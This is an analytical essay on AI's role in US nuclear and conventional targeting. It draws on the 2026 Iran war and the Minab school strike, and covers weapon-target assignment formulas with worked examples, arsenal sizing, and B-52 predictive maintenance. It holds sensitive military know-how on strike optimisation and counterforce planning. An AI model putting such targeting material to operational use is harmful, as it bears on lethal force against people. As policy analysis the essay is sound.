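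By May, US intelligence estimated that Iran had kept about 70 per cent of its mobile launchers, according to a New York Times report summarised in The New Arab's *Despite Trump's claims, US intelligence says Iran retains 70% of missile arsenal* (2026). Iran had also regained access to about 90 per cent of its underground missile sites, which may explain part of the increase. US planners had often chosen to seal tunnel entrances because they were short of bunker-busting bombs. Klare writes that Maven can process damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. If a report records a buried launcher as destroyed, however, the new list will leave it out.

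### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images showed that walls separated it from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image showed a football pitch and play markings. Although the target was a fixed building in plain view, the record still described it as a military facility.

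Anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry described the failures in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Before the war, staff used Maven to do much of the target-list work in several minutes instead of hours. Some CENTCOM personnel expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but the officials did not know why they expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

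The Pentagon has not released the inquiry's report, and accounts of AI's part in the error differ. According to Klare, officials told the New York Times in March that the cause was probably human error, not new technology. Defense One (2026) concluded that Maven had let the process move faster than people could validate it. These explanations can both be true, since people left the record uncorrected for years and the faster process gave them less time to notice.

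CENTCOM officers had derived the school's coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to press reports cited by Human Rights Watch (2026). Nuclear planning relies on the same kind of data for fixed targets, and the agency also assesses how well nuclear targets would withstand an explosion. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told reporters that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. A nuclear planning staff could run such a check in peacetime, when there is time to investigate each warning.

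### What carries over to nuclear targets

The savings in staff time probably carry over best to nuclear targeting, since analysts count vehicles and merge reports in much the same way whatever weapon is used. The strike results are a poorer guide. The White House claimed "overwhelming air dominance" over Iran, and with that advantage aircraft could keep searching and attack missed targets later. Russia or China would contest the air. A counterforce strike would also have to find nearly all the launchers within a short period, because any that survived could fire. A 90 per cent drop in missile attacks is a success in a conventional war, but the remaining 10 per cent would be a catastrophe if the missiles carried nuclear warheads.

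Nuclear planners have some advantages over conventional planners. Intelligence agencies can watch another country's nuclear forces for years before a war and learn their routines. A nuclear explosion also destroys vehicles over a much wider area than a conventional bomb, so planners don't need to know a launcher's location as exactly. This advantage shrinks quickly if the launcher has been driving since it was last seen.

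### The dispute over stability

The case for better tracking begins with American strategy, which, as Vaddi explains, aims to threaten an adversary's nuclear forces. Leaders who believe the United States could find their launchers have less to gain from threatening to use them. If war came anyway, destroying launchers before they fired would reduce the number of warheads landing on American or allied cities.

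Better surveillance might also calm a crisis. Rhombus Power, a company that sells AI forecasting to the US Air Force, says it helped defuse a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that suspicious activity at Pakistani bases was not nuclear preparation. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* repeats this claim, for which the company is the only source.

Critics worry about how a state would react if it thought its second-strike force had become easy to find. Shanahan calls it especially destabilising for states to use AI to detect and continuously monitor each other's nuclear forces on land, at sea and in the air. The threatened state could disperse its launchers early in a crisis, which would look like preparation for an attack. It could also build more launchers, or plan to launch on warning, which would leave less time to discover a false alarm.

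In the invented example, an attacker who misses two or three of the 50 launchers faces nuclear retaliation, which ought to discourage any leader from trying. The defender, however, has to consider whether two or three launchers would be enough to deter the attack, particularly if missile defences might stop some of their missiles. States keep their tracking abilities secret, so a cautious defender will tend to assume the worst. Doubling its force to 100 launchers would cut the chance of the attacker finding them all from 8 per cent to 0.6 per cent. This would restore the defender's confidence but leave both countries facing more weapons.

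The argument therefore depends more on whether the other side comes to fear that AI has made a disarming strike possible than on whether it actually has. Evidence from Iran suggests that a complete disarming strike against mobile launchers would be very difficult, but this may not reassure a government that has fewer tunnels in which to hide its own launchers.

### Striking before launch

"Left of launch" operations try to stop a missile before it leaves the ground. The name comes from a timeline on which events before the launch lie to the left. According to The New Republic, the phrase seems to have first appeared in public in a 2014 memo between the heads of the US Army and Navy, which grouped it with "other non-kinetic means", or methods such as cyberattack that don't rely on physical force. About five years later, a missile defence review by the first Trump administration made attacks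 on missiles before launch part of the country's overall defence posture. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that this amounted to a first-strike capability, and that Russia and China would not accept the US claim that it was defensive.

AI could help locate the launchers and warn that a launch was near. The warnings would have the same problem as the image tiles, because real preparations for a nuclear attack are extremely rare. Suppose a program checks an adversary's bases every day, a real attack is in preparation on one day in 10,000, and the program raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary days. It would give about 100 false warnings for each real one. Exercises would cause more false alarms, since crews practise the same steps they would take in a war.

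The New Republic reports that about 78 per cent of the 32,000 predictions Rhombus's software made in 2023 were accurate. This figure is a poor measure of how well the software predicts rare events such as missile launches, because a program can score highly on easy predictions. A planner would need to know how often the software had wrongly warned of a launch. Acting on a false warning is also more dangerous than most targeting mistakes, because attacking nuclear missiles that were not about to be launched could give their owner a reason to launch the ones that survived.

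The main reply to these fears is that AI also helps states hide their forces. A state can use it to predict satellite passes, vary its launchers' routes or test camouflage against its own image classifiers. Iran's experience suggests that older methods still work, since its launchers survived largely through tunnels and movement.

Experts disagree most sharply about submarines. McGuire thinks it is unsafe to bet that such large vessels can stay hidden for even the next five to ten years, although he would still build the Navy's new Columbia-class submarines. Vaddi does not think the oceans are close to becoming transparent, and he expects navies to use AI to hide submarines as well as to find them. But he adds that even a 10 per cent increase in the risk to American submarines might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces.

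Vaddi can imagine countries agreeing in calmer times to leave each other's missile submarines alone. But he thinks the United States, which wants its adversaries to have secure second-strike forces in peacetime, would want to be able to find and destroy those forces in a nuclear war. He therefore doubts that Washington would give up the technology to do so.

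## Assigning weapons to targets

Once planners have a target list, they decide which weapons to use against which targets. Conventional software already does much of the arithmetic, so AI has less to add here than in surveillance. Before running any program, planners have to answer harder questions, such as how much each target matters and how much harm to civilians is too much.

### What the first computers did

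The US military began automating parts of its nuclear operations in the late 1950s. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an air-defence network that combined radar tracks of Soviet bombers and directed fighters and missiles towards them. Before that, people matched each interceptor to a bomber by hand.

War planners were using computers by the time they wrote SIOP-63, the version of the Single Integrated Operational Plan that took effect in August 1962. Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) describes the process. The staff started with an inventory of about 12,000 installations in the Soviet Union, China and their allies, and kept a file of the strategically important ones on computer tape. A computer grouped neighbouring installations into "target islands", then searched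 for the fewest aim points that would achieve the required damage.

Planners seem to have done the next step largely by hand. They chose a sortie and an aim point, studied the defences, sketched a route and estimated the chance that the weapon would arrive. If the chance was too low, they tried to improve the flight or chose another sortie. The plan included 1,712 aircraft, and one aircraft could have different targets under each of five attack options. The National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* traces those options to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's search for alternatives to attacking cities. At the end, planners again used computers, this time to find conflicts in arrival times. The whole job took a staff of 186, working longer days, about eight months.

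People also set the numbers used in the calculation, and a faster computer would not have settled their arguments about them. The Joint Chiefs required a 90 per cent expectation of severe damage to bomber bases, known missile sites and several other kinds of target. A committee settled disputes over planning factors, including the share of missile warheads that would be duds. The Navy complained that the points system for valuing targets suited Strategic Air Command better than the other commands. The Army and Navy also wanted damage estimates to include fire and radiation as well as blast, which would have reduced the number of weapons each target needed.

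Thirty years later, people still made many of these decisions. USSTRATCOM (1994) set out requirements for modernising its Strategic War Planning System, which dated from the 1960s and had grown to about 20 million lines of code. The command expected about 50 planners to use the system for weapon assignment and another 30 for targeting. The command usually reported results as damage expectancy, but it also listed other measures of a plan's quality and left the trade-offs between them to "planner judgment" rather than combining them into a single score. The current software may work differently, but the public record gives little detail about it.

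### The assignment problem

Researchers usually reduce the task to a formula. They choose how many weapons of each type to send to each target so that as little value as possible survives, without using more weapons than they have:

- expected surviving value = Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ
- stock limit: Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ Sᵢ for every weapon type i

Here i stands for a type of weapon and j for a target. Vⱼ is the value of destroying target j, and pᵢⱼ is the chance that one weapon of type i destroys it. In nuclear planning, that chance would be the weapon's damage expectancy against the target. The plan is the set of values xᵢⱼ, the whole number of weapons of type i sent to each target j. Sᵢ is the number of weapons of type i in stock. Σ means "add up" and Π means "multiply together".

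For each target, the formula multiplies together the chances that each weapon sent there fails, which gives the chance that the target survives. Multiplying that by the target's value and adding up the results for all targets gives the expected surviving value. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) writes the same problem as maximising expected damage. Both versions give the same plan, because expected damage is the targets' total value minus the expected surviving value.

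Suppose a planner has four identical weapons and three targets, A, B and C, worth 10, 6 and 4 units. Each weapon has a 0.7 chance of destroying its target. The table shows how much expected value each additional weapon assigned to a target would remove.

| Target | Value | First weapon | Second weapon | Third weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7.0 | 2.1 | 0.63 |
| B | 6 | 4.2 | 1.26 | 0.38 |
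| C | 4 | 2.8 | 0.84 | 0.25 |

The four largest gains are 7.0, 4.2, 2.8 and 2.1, so the best plan sends two weapons to A and one each to B and C. It removes 16.1 of the 20 units and leaves 3.9.

Suppose an analyst mistakenly gives C a value of 1. A first weapon on C would appear to remove only 0.7 units, less than a second weapon on B, so the best plan becomes two on A, two on B and none on C. The program's output would show an expected surviving value of 2.44, which looks better than 3.9. But if C is really worth 4, the plan leaves 5.44. The calculation is correct in both cases, and nothing in the output would reveal the mistake. The plan changes if C is given any value below 1.8.

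### Exact, heuristic and learned methods

When the weapons are identical, a planner can find the best overall assignment by repeatedly making the single assignment that gains the most. This greedy method can fail when the weapons differ. Suppose weapon X has a 0.9 chance of destroying either of two targets, worth 10 and 8, while weapon Y has a 0.8 chance against the first but only 0.2 against the second. A planner using the greedy method would assign X to the first target, because that is the largest single gain, and then Y to the second. The expected value destroyed would be 10.6. Assigning Y to the first target and X to the second would raise it to 15.2.

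Trying every combination soon becomes impossible. If each of 20 different weapons can go to any of 12 targets, there are about 4 × 10²¹ possible plans. A 1986 proof, cited in *Weapon-Target Assignment Problem with Interference Constraints using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2019), showed that the general problem is NP-complete. In practice, nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every large case quickly, though many particular cases are still manageable.

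Exact methods rule out whole groups of plans without checking each one. The program discards a group if it can prove that no plan in it could beat the best one found so far. If the program finishes, its plan is guaranteed to be the best under the stated assumptions. If it runs out of time, it can often still give a limit on how much better the best plan could be than the one it found.

Heuristic methods use rules that usually find a good plan quickly but don't guarantee the best one. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) adapts one of these, the greedy method, for weapons that share the work and can communicate only sparingly. Evolutionary methods start with many plans, then repeatedly combine and alter the better ones. *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) uses an evolutionary method to reduce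 both the number of surviving targets and the number of weapons used. These goals conflict, so someone still has to decide how many more weapons to use for a small reduction in surviving targets.

Learned methods do most of their computation in advance. Engineers train a neural network on many invented cases, and the network can then propose an assignment for a new case almost immediately. There is usually no guarantee that its plans are good, especially for cases unlike the training examples.

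### A test of a learned method

Gaudet, Drozd and Furfaro (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Weapons to Targets Assignment in a Hypersonic strike*, compared all three kinds of method in simulated strikes. They trained their network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and adjusts itself to get a higher score. In each strike, 10 to 20 hypersonic weapons were assigned to 4 to 12 moving targets, and defences shot some of the weapons down. The score was the total value of the targets destroyed.

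The main benchmark was an optimisation program meant to find the best assignment. The second was a simple rule that spread weapons across the targets while favouring valuable ones. The table shows each method's median score over 30,000 simulated strikes, as a percentage of the optimisation program's median score.

| Scenario | Average chance of interception | Learned method | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
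| Training conditions | 63% | 92% | 62% |
| Weaker defences | 35% | 89% | 82% |
| Stronger defences | 71% | 94% | 56% |
| More errors in judging target values | 61% | 91% | 62% |
| Defences concentrate on weapons aimed at valuable targets | 70% | 93% | 57% |
| Shorter starting range | 61% | 93% | 61% |

The learned method took about 1.5 milliseconds, against an average of two seconds for the optimisation program. Under the training conditions, the program's slowest case took more than a minute. In another scenario, it had not finished one case after 24 hours, and the researchers stopped it. It also ran out of memory with more than 20 weapons and 12 targets. The learned method handled up to 60 weapons and 36 targets and still beat the simple rule, but without the optimisation program's results for comparison, the researchers could not tell how close it came to the best plan.

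These results are promising for the problem studied. The weapons had only 8 to 16 seconds between detecting the targets and reaching them, so a two-second calculation was a serious delay. But the simple rule was a weak baseline, because it ignored flight time and therefore much of the risk of interception. The memory limit came from one open-source program, and researchers have published other exact and heuristic algorithms since at least 2007. Comparing the learned method with the best of those would give a better measure of what learning adds.

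The simulation also allowed far less time than nuclear planning does. Its simulated weapons chose among targets in their last seconds of flight, whereas STRATCOM's planners work over months in peacetime and perhaps minutes or hours in a crisis. Even a planner with only five minutes has little reason to accept a plan with 8 per cent less expected value to save two seconds.

When Gaudet and colleagues doubled the chance of misjudging a target's value from 10 to 20 per cent, the learned method's median score fell only from 13.05 to 12.81. However, the errors were random and moved a target's value up or down by just one step. The test did not cover a staff that consistently undervalues one kind of target, whose errors would all push the plan in the same direction.

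### Where machine learning could help

McDonnell and colleagues list better weaponeering among the goals most likely to drive American use of AI in nuclear operations. CSIS's *Left of Launch* includes modelling, simulation and optimisation among four areas where AI could enter the nuclear enterprise well before any launch decision.

A fast approximate method would be most useful for testing assumptions. Suppose a staff wants to see how a plan changes under 100,000 combinations of target values and success probabilities. On one computer, the exact program would take more than two days at two seconds per calculation, while the approximate method would take two and a half minutes at 1.5 milliseconds. Planners could then run the exact program on the few cases where the plan changed sharply. Running the exact program on many computers at once could also provide some of this benefit.

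Machine learning could also help estimate the inputs. A program might find patterns in missile test records that improve the reliability estimate for an ageing weapon. It would have much less data for estimating whether a missile would get past an enemy's defences, because nobody has fought a large nuclear war. Engineers could train it on simulations, but its estimates would then depend on the simulations' assumptions.

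A language model could also help check a draft plan against written guidance. The staff behind SIOP-63 spent two months working out what their instructions meant. A model could gather the relevant passages and flag assignments that seem to conflict with them, leaving an officer or lawyer to decide. Ordinary software is enough for simple rules, such as withholding attacks on a certain country, because it can look up the country of each aim point. A language model would be more useful where the wording is ambiguous, but it is also most likely to miss a conflict there.

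There is less reason to use a language model for the assignment itself. Once planners have settled the values, probabilities and limits, the remaining problem is mathematical, and an optimisation program can solve it without interpreting any text. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) proposes using a language model to reassign weapons as a situation changes, but justifying that would require evidence that the model finds better plans than existing methods, or finds them faster.

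### False precision

The formula gives a single number, which can look more certain than it is. In the three-target example, the plan of two, one and one is the best for any success probability above about 0.37, but the expected surviving value is 7.5 units if the probability is 0.5 and 2.4 if it is 0.8. The staff could therefore have good reason to trust the plan even when they have very little reason to trust the forecast of surviving value.

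Even if 0.7 is right, 3.9 is an average over many imagined strikes, and a single strike has only about a 45 per cent chance of destroying all three targets. The formula also ignores shared faults. If both weapons sent to A always worked or failed together, the second would add nothing and the expected surviving value would rise to 6.0. A leader who saw only "3.9 of 20" would not know these odds or the assumptions behind the figure.

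### Values hidden in the objective

An objective function is the formula that a program tries to maximise or minimise, so choosing one means deciding what counts as success. The standard version adds up the targets' values as if they were independent. But if either of two command posts can run the same missile force, destroying one may achieve almost nothing unless the other is destroyed too. A planner could add a term for the pair, but someone would first have to recognise the connection.

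Damage requirements can have a similar effect. A Joint Staff review from June 1964, which the National Security Archive (2018) obtained and published, shows that the war plan required 95 per cent damage to the highest-priority nuclear targets. The Archive calls it an "overkill" plan. Two of the weapons from the example would meet a 90 per cent requirement, since together they have a 91 per cent chance of success, but a 95 per cent requirement would take three. Raising the requirement by five points would therefore increase the number of weapons needed for each target by 50 per cent, which also affects any argument about the size of the arsenal.

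Some considerations are hard to put into an objective. The US Air Force's *Planning Considerations* (2020) tells commanders of nuclear forces to take account of how coalition partners perceive nuclear operations. A staff could score an ally's alarm out of ten, but it would have no obvious way to convert that score into an equivalent number of destroyed missile launchers.

### Limits on civilian harm

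Some rules in the law of armed conflict are easier to program than others. A list of places that nobody may attack is straightforward if the records are correct. Proportionality is harder. The rule prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage, but there is no numerical threshold for "excessive", and what counts as excessive depends on the particular attack.

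One way to account for civilian harm is to give it a weight and include it in the objective. Suppose each weapon sent to target A in the example causes one unit of civilian harm, and weapons sent to B and C cause none. If the weight makes a unit of harm equal to 0.8 units of target value, the program still sends two weapons to A. At 0.9, it sends one of them to B instead. This small change in the weight changes who is in danger, and no experiment can establish what the weight should be.

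The other way is to set a cap on civilian harm that no plan may exceed. This avoids openly trading civilian lives against targets, but if harm is not part of the objective, two plans below the cap score equally well on harm even when one would kill far more people. A plan can also stay under a total cap while including one grossly disproportionate attack among many that cause little harm. Planners would need to examine individual attacks as well as the total, and look for less harmful alternatives even when a plan is within the cap.

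The planners of SIOP-63 had trouble meeting the Joint Chiefs' limits on the radiation dose from fallout in friendly, neutral and Soviet-allied areas around the Soviet Union and China. The previous plan had estimated fallout as if only one weapon would reach each aim point. The new guidance required planners to add up the doses, and the totals exceeded the limits in some places. Planners reduced yields and raised burst heights as far as they could, but some versions of the plan were still over the limits. The calculation left out fallout from enemy weapons.

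The Joint Chiefs approved the plan anyway in June 1962, but told the staff to keep looking for ways to comply and had the Joint Staff review the limits. A modern optimisation program given the same limits as strict constraints would have reported that no acceptable plan existed. Someone would still have had to decide whether to accept less damage to the targets or more radiation for people in nearby countries. AI could find the conflict sooner and might find a compliant plan that people had missed, but it could not settle that choice on technical grounds.

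### Auditing a written objective

Supporters of formal methods can reply that people make these trade-offs whether or not they write them down. When a planner balances target damage against civilian harm by judgement, nobody else can see exactly how much weight each received. A written objective lets a lawyer or another planner find the weights, challenge them and rerun the calculation with different ones. The Navy could object to the target points system in 1961 partly because the system was explicit. Mishra and Reiner note that nuclear planners have historically favoured systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable, and a conventional optimisation program fits that preference well.

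This is a good argument for writing the objective down, but its strength depends on who can read the objective. In nuclear planning, the values and limits are secret, so only a small group of cleared people could audit them, and some of those people may have chosen the numbers. They would also have to look for missing terms, such as the link between the two command posts, because checking the existing terms would not reveal an omission.

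A learned method's reasons for a particular assignment are harder to trace, but checking its plan is much easier than finding the best one. A reviewer can score any proposed assignment with the original formula and test it against every stated limit in a fraction of a second. The staff could reject a plan that breaks a limit or scores worse than the one they already have. If C's value is wrong, though, the wrong plan will pass this check too.

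## Deciding the size and readiness of the force

The assignment formula takes the number of weapons in stock as given. Deciding that number takes years because it involves Congress, factories and sometimes treaties. Military staffs also have to know each day how many of the weapons they could use, since some bombers, for example, may be under repair. Officials and analysts have proposed using AI for both jobs, but the public evidence is mostly about maintenance.

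### How many weapons are enough

In the three-target example, four weapons left 3.9 of the original 20 units of value. A planner with more weapons would send the fifth to B, the sixth to C and the seventh to A.

| Weapons | Value removed by the last weapon | Value left | Share of value removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.10 | 3.90 | 80.5% |
| 5 | 1.26 | 2.64 | 86.8% |
| 6 | 0.84 | 1.80 | 91.0% |
| 7 | 0.63 | 1.17 | 94.2% |
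| 8 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 96.0% |

Each extra weapon removes less value than the one before, because its target has probably been destroyed already. But the calculation doesn't determine how many weapons are enough. A government that wants to remove 80 per cent of the value needs four weapons, and one that wants to remove 95 per cent needs eight. Choosing between these standards requires political judgements about what would deter a particular group of leaders, how much risk to accept and how much to spend, although a program can calculate what each standard would cost.

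### Simulating arsenals

The example assumes that all the weapons are available when the order comes. In a retaliatory strike, the enemy's attack would already have destroyed some of them. Planners can use a simulation to estimate how many would be left:

1. The staff describe a possible arsenal, including the number of weapons of each type, where they are and how many are on alert.
2. They describe the adversary's forces, the attack and how much warning it would give.
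3. The program draws at random which weapons survive, using an estimated probability for each.
4. It assigns the survivors to targets and adds up the expected damage.
5. It repeats the process thousands of times, then does the same for other attacks and other arsenals.

Suppose two arsenals have 12 weapons each. One keeps every weapon in its own silo, and the other puts six on each of two submarines. To keep the sums simple, this example gives each silo and each submarine a 50 per cent chance of surviving, although a submarine at sea would be much safer than a silo. On average, six weapons survive in either arsenal. The chance that at least four survive is 93 per cent for the silos and 75 per cent for the submarines. If the government needs at least six survivors, the chance drops to 61 per cent for the silos but stays at 75 per cent for the submarines. The standard that leaders choose can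 therefore change which mix of weapons looks better, as well as how many they need.

A full study would cover far more cases. Testing 200 arsenals against 500 combinations of enemy forces and attacks, with 1,000 random draws for each pairing, would take 100 million runs. At one second per run, a single computer would need more than three years.

As with weapon assignment, a fast approximate method could shorten this work. Engineers would train a model, called a surrogate, on a sample of full simulation runs to estimate the results of others. It would be least reliable for unusual combinations, such as a surprise attack while most submarines are in port, and these may matter most. Searching its estimates for the best arsenal would also tend to favour those whose performance it overestimates, so staff would need to run the full simulation on the leading candidates.

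A program could also search for the attack that would do the most damage to a given arsenal. This might be more useful than searching for the best arsenal, because people tend to prepare for attacks they have already thought of.

A learning program could also help find which assumptions most affect a result. It could sort thousands of simulated wars into successes and failures, then look for the conditions that separate them. It might find that one arsenal nearly always fails when fewer than half its submarines are at sea, however good the enemy's missile defences are. Officials would then know that submarine maintenance deserved more attention than another study of those defences. The program could find this only if the staff had varied the number of submarines at sea in the simulations.

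If the simulation holds the adversary's arsenal fixed, any of these methods could overstate the benefit of new American weapons, because Russia or China might respond by building more of their own. Analysts can add a rule for how rivals respond, but they have little evidence to base it on.

There is little public evidence that STRATCOM uses AI for such studies. The New Republic found that a contractor, DEFCON AI, had advertised for a specialist in STRATCOM's programmes to help build a modelling and simulation environment. It was meant to support analysis "across the nuclear deterrence mission set". The advertisement suggests the company hopes to sell such a tool, but not that STRATCOM has one or would use it to compare arsenals.

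### Planning against Russia and China together

The main American debate about the size of the arsenal is over whether the country needs more weapons now that China is expanding its own. In 2023 a congressional commission argued that the United States would soon face two nuclear peers, and the government's 2024 employment strategy required planners to account for "new deterrence challenges", according to the Congressional Research Service. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026.

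The number of weapons needed in the three-target example depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose each of two adversaries has the same three targets, and leaders want to be able to remove 90 per cent of the targets' value. They need six weapons if they expect to fight only one adversary and 12 if they must be able to strike both. They need ten to strike both if they accept removing 80 per cent of the value of the second adversary's targets.

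In his March 2026 testimony, Kadlec, the Pentagon's nuclear policy chief, called for a force that could inflict "unacceptable costs" on both countries in any contingency, even if the United States was already fighting a major conventional war with one of them. He said this did not mean matching their combined arsenals "warhead for warhead", according to the text reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank. A simulation could test a force against this standard only after someone had defined which costs each country's leaders would find unacceptable.

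The number of warheads needed also depends heavily on whether planners target the new Chinese missiles. In testimony the same day, Correll listed up to 50 silos for another type of missile, in addition to Cotton's 320. Assigning two warheads to each silo would take up to 740, nearly half of the 1,550 deployed strategic warheads that New START allowed the United States. A strategy of threatening a fixed set of military headquarters and arms factories would need no extra warheads for the silos.

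Supporters of a larger force can argue that if the United States did not target China's silos, China could fire any missiles left in them at American cities. Opponents can reply that China might launch first, in which case the American warheads would hit empty silos. Faster simulation could estimate the results in both cases, but leaders would still have to decide which one to plan for.

The current plan is for 100 new B-21 bombers, but Correll said STRATCOM was working with the Air Force and the Pentagon to settle the final number. In the same statement he called AI and machine learning "now integral" to STRATCOM's mission, but the use he gave was analysing large streams of data, which need not involve deciding how many bombers to buy.

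### Reporting which forces are ready

Bombers link the long-term question to the daily one because they also fight conventional wars. The campaign against Iran pushed the bomber fleet to its limits, according to *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces* (Davis, 2026), an April statement to the Senate by General Stephen Davis, head of Air Force Global Strike Command. His command runs the country's bombers and land-based missiles.

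STRATCOM receives reports on these forces through a centre at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The centre's staff track the locations of the bombers and their weapons, the condition of the missile fields and communications, major maintenance, and convoys carrying nuclear weapons. STRATCOM uses the reports for "planning and execution", according to the U.S. Air Force fact sheet *Joint Nuclear Operations Center*. The fact sheet does not mention AI, but software could also compare these records and flag an aircraft listed as ready at one base and under repair at another.

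Davis told the Senate that 98 per cent of the Minuteman III missiles were mission capable, but only 53 per cent of the 76 B-52 bombers were available. That is about 40 aircraft, and the command's target is 55. Better maintenance could therefore return many more bombers than missiles to service. However, Davis listed 410 risks from ageing parts that could affect the Minuteman, so keeping it at 98 per cent will take work.

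### Predicting failures and finding parts

Predictive maintenance means replacing a part because data suggest that it will soon fail. The Air Force's official software for this is the Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant, or PANDA. One of its two methods uses machine learning to find patterns in past failures, and the other analyses readings from an aircraft's sensors for signs that a part is wearing out. According to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *PANDA*, the office that runs the programme says it saves "thousands of maintenance hours every year", but gives no breakdown by aircraft. Defense Daily's *Air Force to Add 12 Weapons Systems for AI/ML-Informed Predictive Maintenance* named the B-52 among the aircraft due to be added to the machine-learning method.

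Davis told the Senate that the Nuclear Operations Centralized System, built by an airman who had taken the command's coding course, saves more than 10,000 working hours a year. That is roughly the work of five full-time staff. The system replaced a large collection of outdated trackers. This was the most precise saving Davis gave, but he did not describe the software as AI. He also said the Air Force was introducing a digital twin, a detailed computer model of an aircraft, to help predict failures on the B-1B, a conventional bomber. He gave no results for it.

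A failure forecast helps only if maintainers can act on it. Suppose a planned replacement grounds an aircraft for one day and an unexpected failure grounds it for ten. Replacing the part early saves time on average if the chance of failure is above 10 per cent and a spare is available. Spares for the B-52 often aren't available. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported in July 2026 that a new B-52 part takes at least two years to order and deliver. Many of the original manufacturers have gone out of business or stopped making the parts. A month's warning would be too short to get a replacement, but it could help the Air Force decide which aircraft should get the last one in stock.

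Crews often take parts from one B-52 to repair another. Davis said this took 13,800 working hours in the 2025 fiscal year, and that the command recently had to strip parts from six aircraft to carry out a single order. A program could choose the swaps that ground the fewest aircraft, but it would not increase the supply of parts.

Some failures are also missing from the data. Starting in 2022, B-52s spent an average of about 58 more days at the repair depot, partly because maintainers found unexpected corrosion in the wings. A program trained on earlier repairs would have been unlikely to predict this corrosion. Once maintainers understood the problem, they added inspections and prepared standard kits of parts, which reduced the delay. A forecasting program could use records from these inspections to estimate how many kits the depot will need.

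GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) found that the services had, until recently, made limited progress in adopting predictive maintenance, which the Pentagon first told them to do about 20 years earlier. Defense News' *Predictive maintenance works. Why isn't the military using it more?* (2022) reported that the services had pilot projects but did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts. Overworked crews were reluctant to repair parts that had not yet broken. This reluctance is the reverse of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In one trial aboard a ship, the crew acted on more of the warnings after engineers corrected the algorithms and taught the sailors how the method worked, according to The Cipher Brief's *Is AI the Right Fit for Predictive Military Maintenance?*

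By July 2026 the Air Force was adopting AI predictive maintenance tools for its engines, typically engines similar to commercial ones, an Air Force official said in *USAF adopts predictive maintenance AI tools to speed sustainment efforts* (McDonald, 2026). The Air Force plans to start installing commercially sourced engines on the B-52 in fiscal year 2031. The bomber may then benefit more from predictive maintenance than it does with its current engines, whose spare parts come almost entirely from other B-52 engines.

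### Scheduling crews, patrols and transport

Scheduling resembles weapon assignment, since planners match limited people and equipment to tasks under fixed rules. A submarine schedule must leave time for repairs and crew training while keeping enough boats at sea. The schedule matters because submarines provide about 70 per cent of the country's day-to-day nuclear capability, according to Correll. Conventional optimisation software suits the task, and machine learning could help by estimating how long each repair will take.

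Such estimates can be badly out of date. The average B-52 spent 219 days at the depot in 2020 and 340 in 2025, so a planner who used the old figure would have expected aircraft back about four months too early, on average. Staff shortages also limit the force. Davis said the ten nuclear career fields that his command watches most closely had, on average, 80 per cent of the people they needed.

An efficient schedule can also be predictable. If a program always sends weapons convoys by the shortest route, an observer can learn where to wait. Planners would have to make the program vary routes and times, even if this made journeys longer.

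### How safe these uses are

Many analysts see logistics and maintenance as lower-risk uses of AI because the work is far removed from a launch decision. CSIS also classes them as lower-risk but says they will probably still need risk management. Many mistakes are also easy to catch, since a mechanic can inspect a part before removing it. A false alarm usually wastes a part and some time.

McDonnell and colleagues are more cautious and put operations and maintenance among the uses whose effect on nuclear risk is uncertain. Better maintenance makes a weapon less likely to fail if a President orders its use. It also makes more weapons available, and McDonnell and colleagues could not say whether that would make leaders more or less likely to escalate.

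Planners can also use maintenance forecasts directly in strike plans. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center lists, as the first benefit of predictive maintenance, that mission planners can choose the "most reliable force package". Suppose a strike option needs ten bombers, and a program estimates that each has a 95 per cent chance of being ready. If those chances are independent, all ten will be ready about 60 per cent of the time. If each bomber's true chance is 85 per cent, that falls to about 20 per cent. A faulty software update could produce the same error across the whole fleet, whereas a mechanic's mistake may affect only one aircraft.

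Missile reliability figures are also hard to check. The Air Force uses Minuteman test launches to evaluate STRATCOM's reliability models and planning factors, but Davis warned that test equipment will become scarce as the missile nears retirement. Twenty successful launches in a row would give engineers 95 per cent confidence that the missile is at least 86 per cent reliable. With only ten, that figure would fall to 74 per cent, and a machine-learning program could not replace the data from the missing launches.

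The other danger is that someone could break into a combined database of repairs, convoys and base security and learn when the force was weakest, or change the records so that planners relied on aircraft that could not fly. The Pentagon treats some of this information as sensitive even in summary form, so GAO left details of the B-52's mission-capable rates out of its public report. Davis said his command uses machine learning to detect intrusions on its networks.

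CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says nuclear risk depends partly on how far an AI system becomes a single point of failure. A maintenance program at one base poses little of this risk, but a shared program that every planner relied on for the status of the force could pose much more. Keeping the records on separate networks would limit what an intruder could steal or alter, but it would also keep the data divided, which Cotton and Correll have complained about.

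## Building and revising strike options

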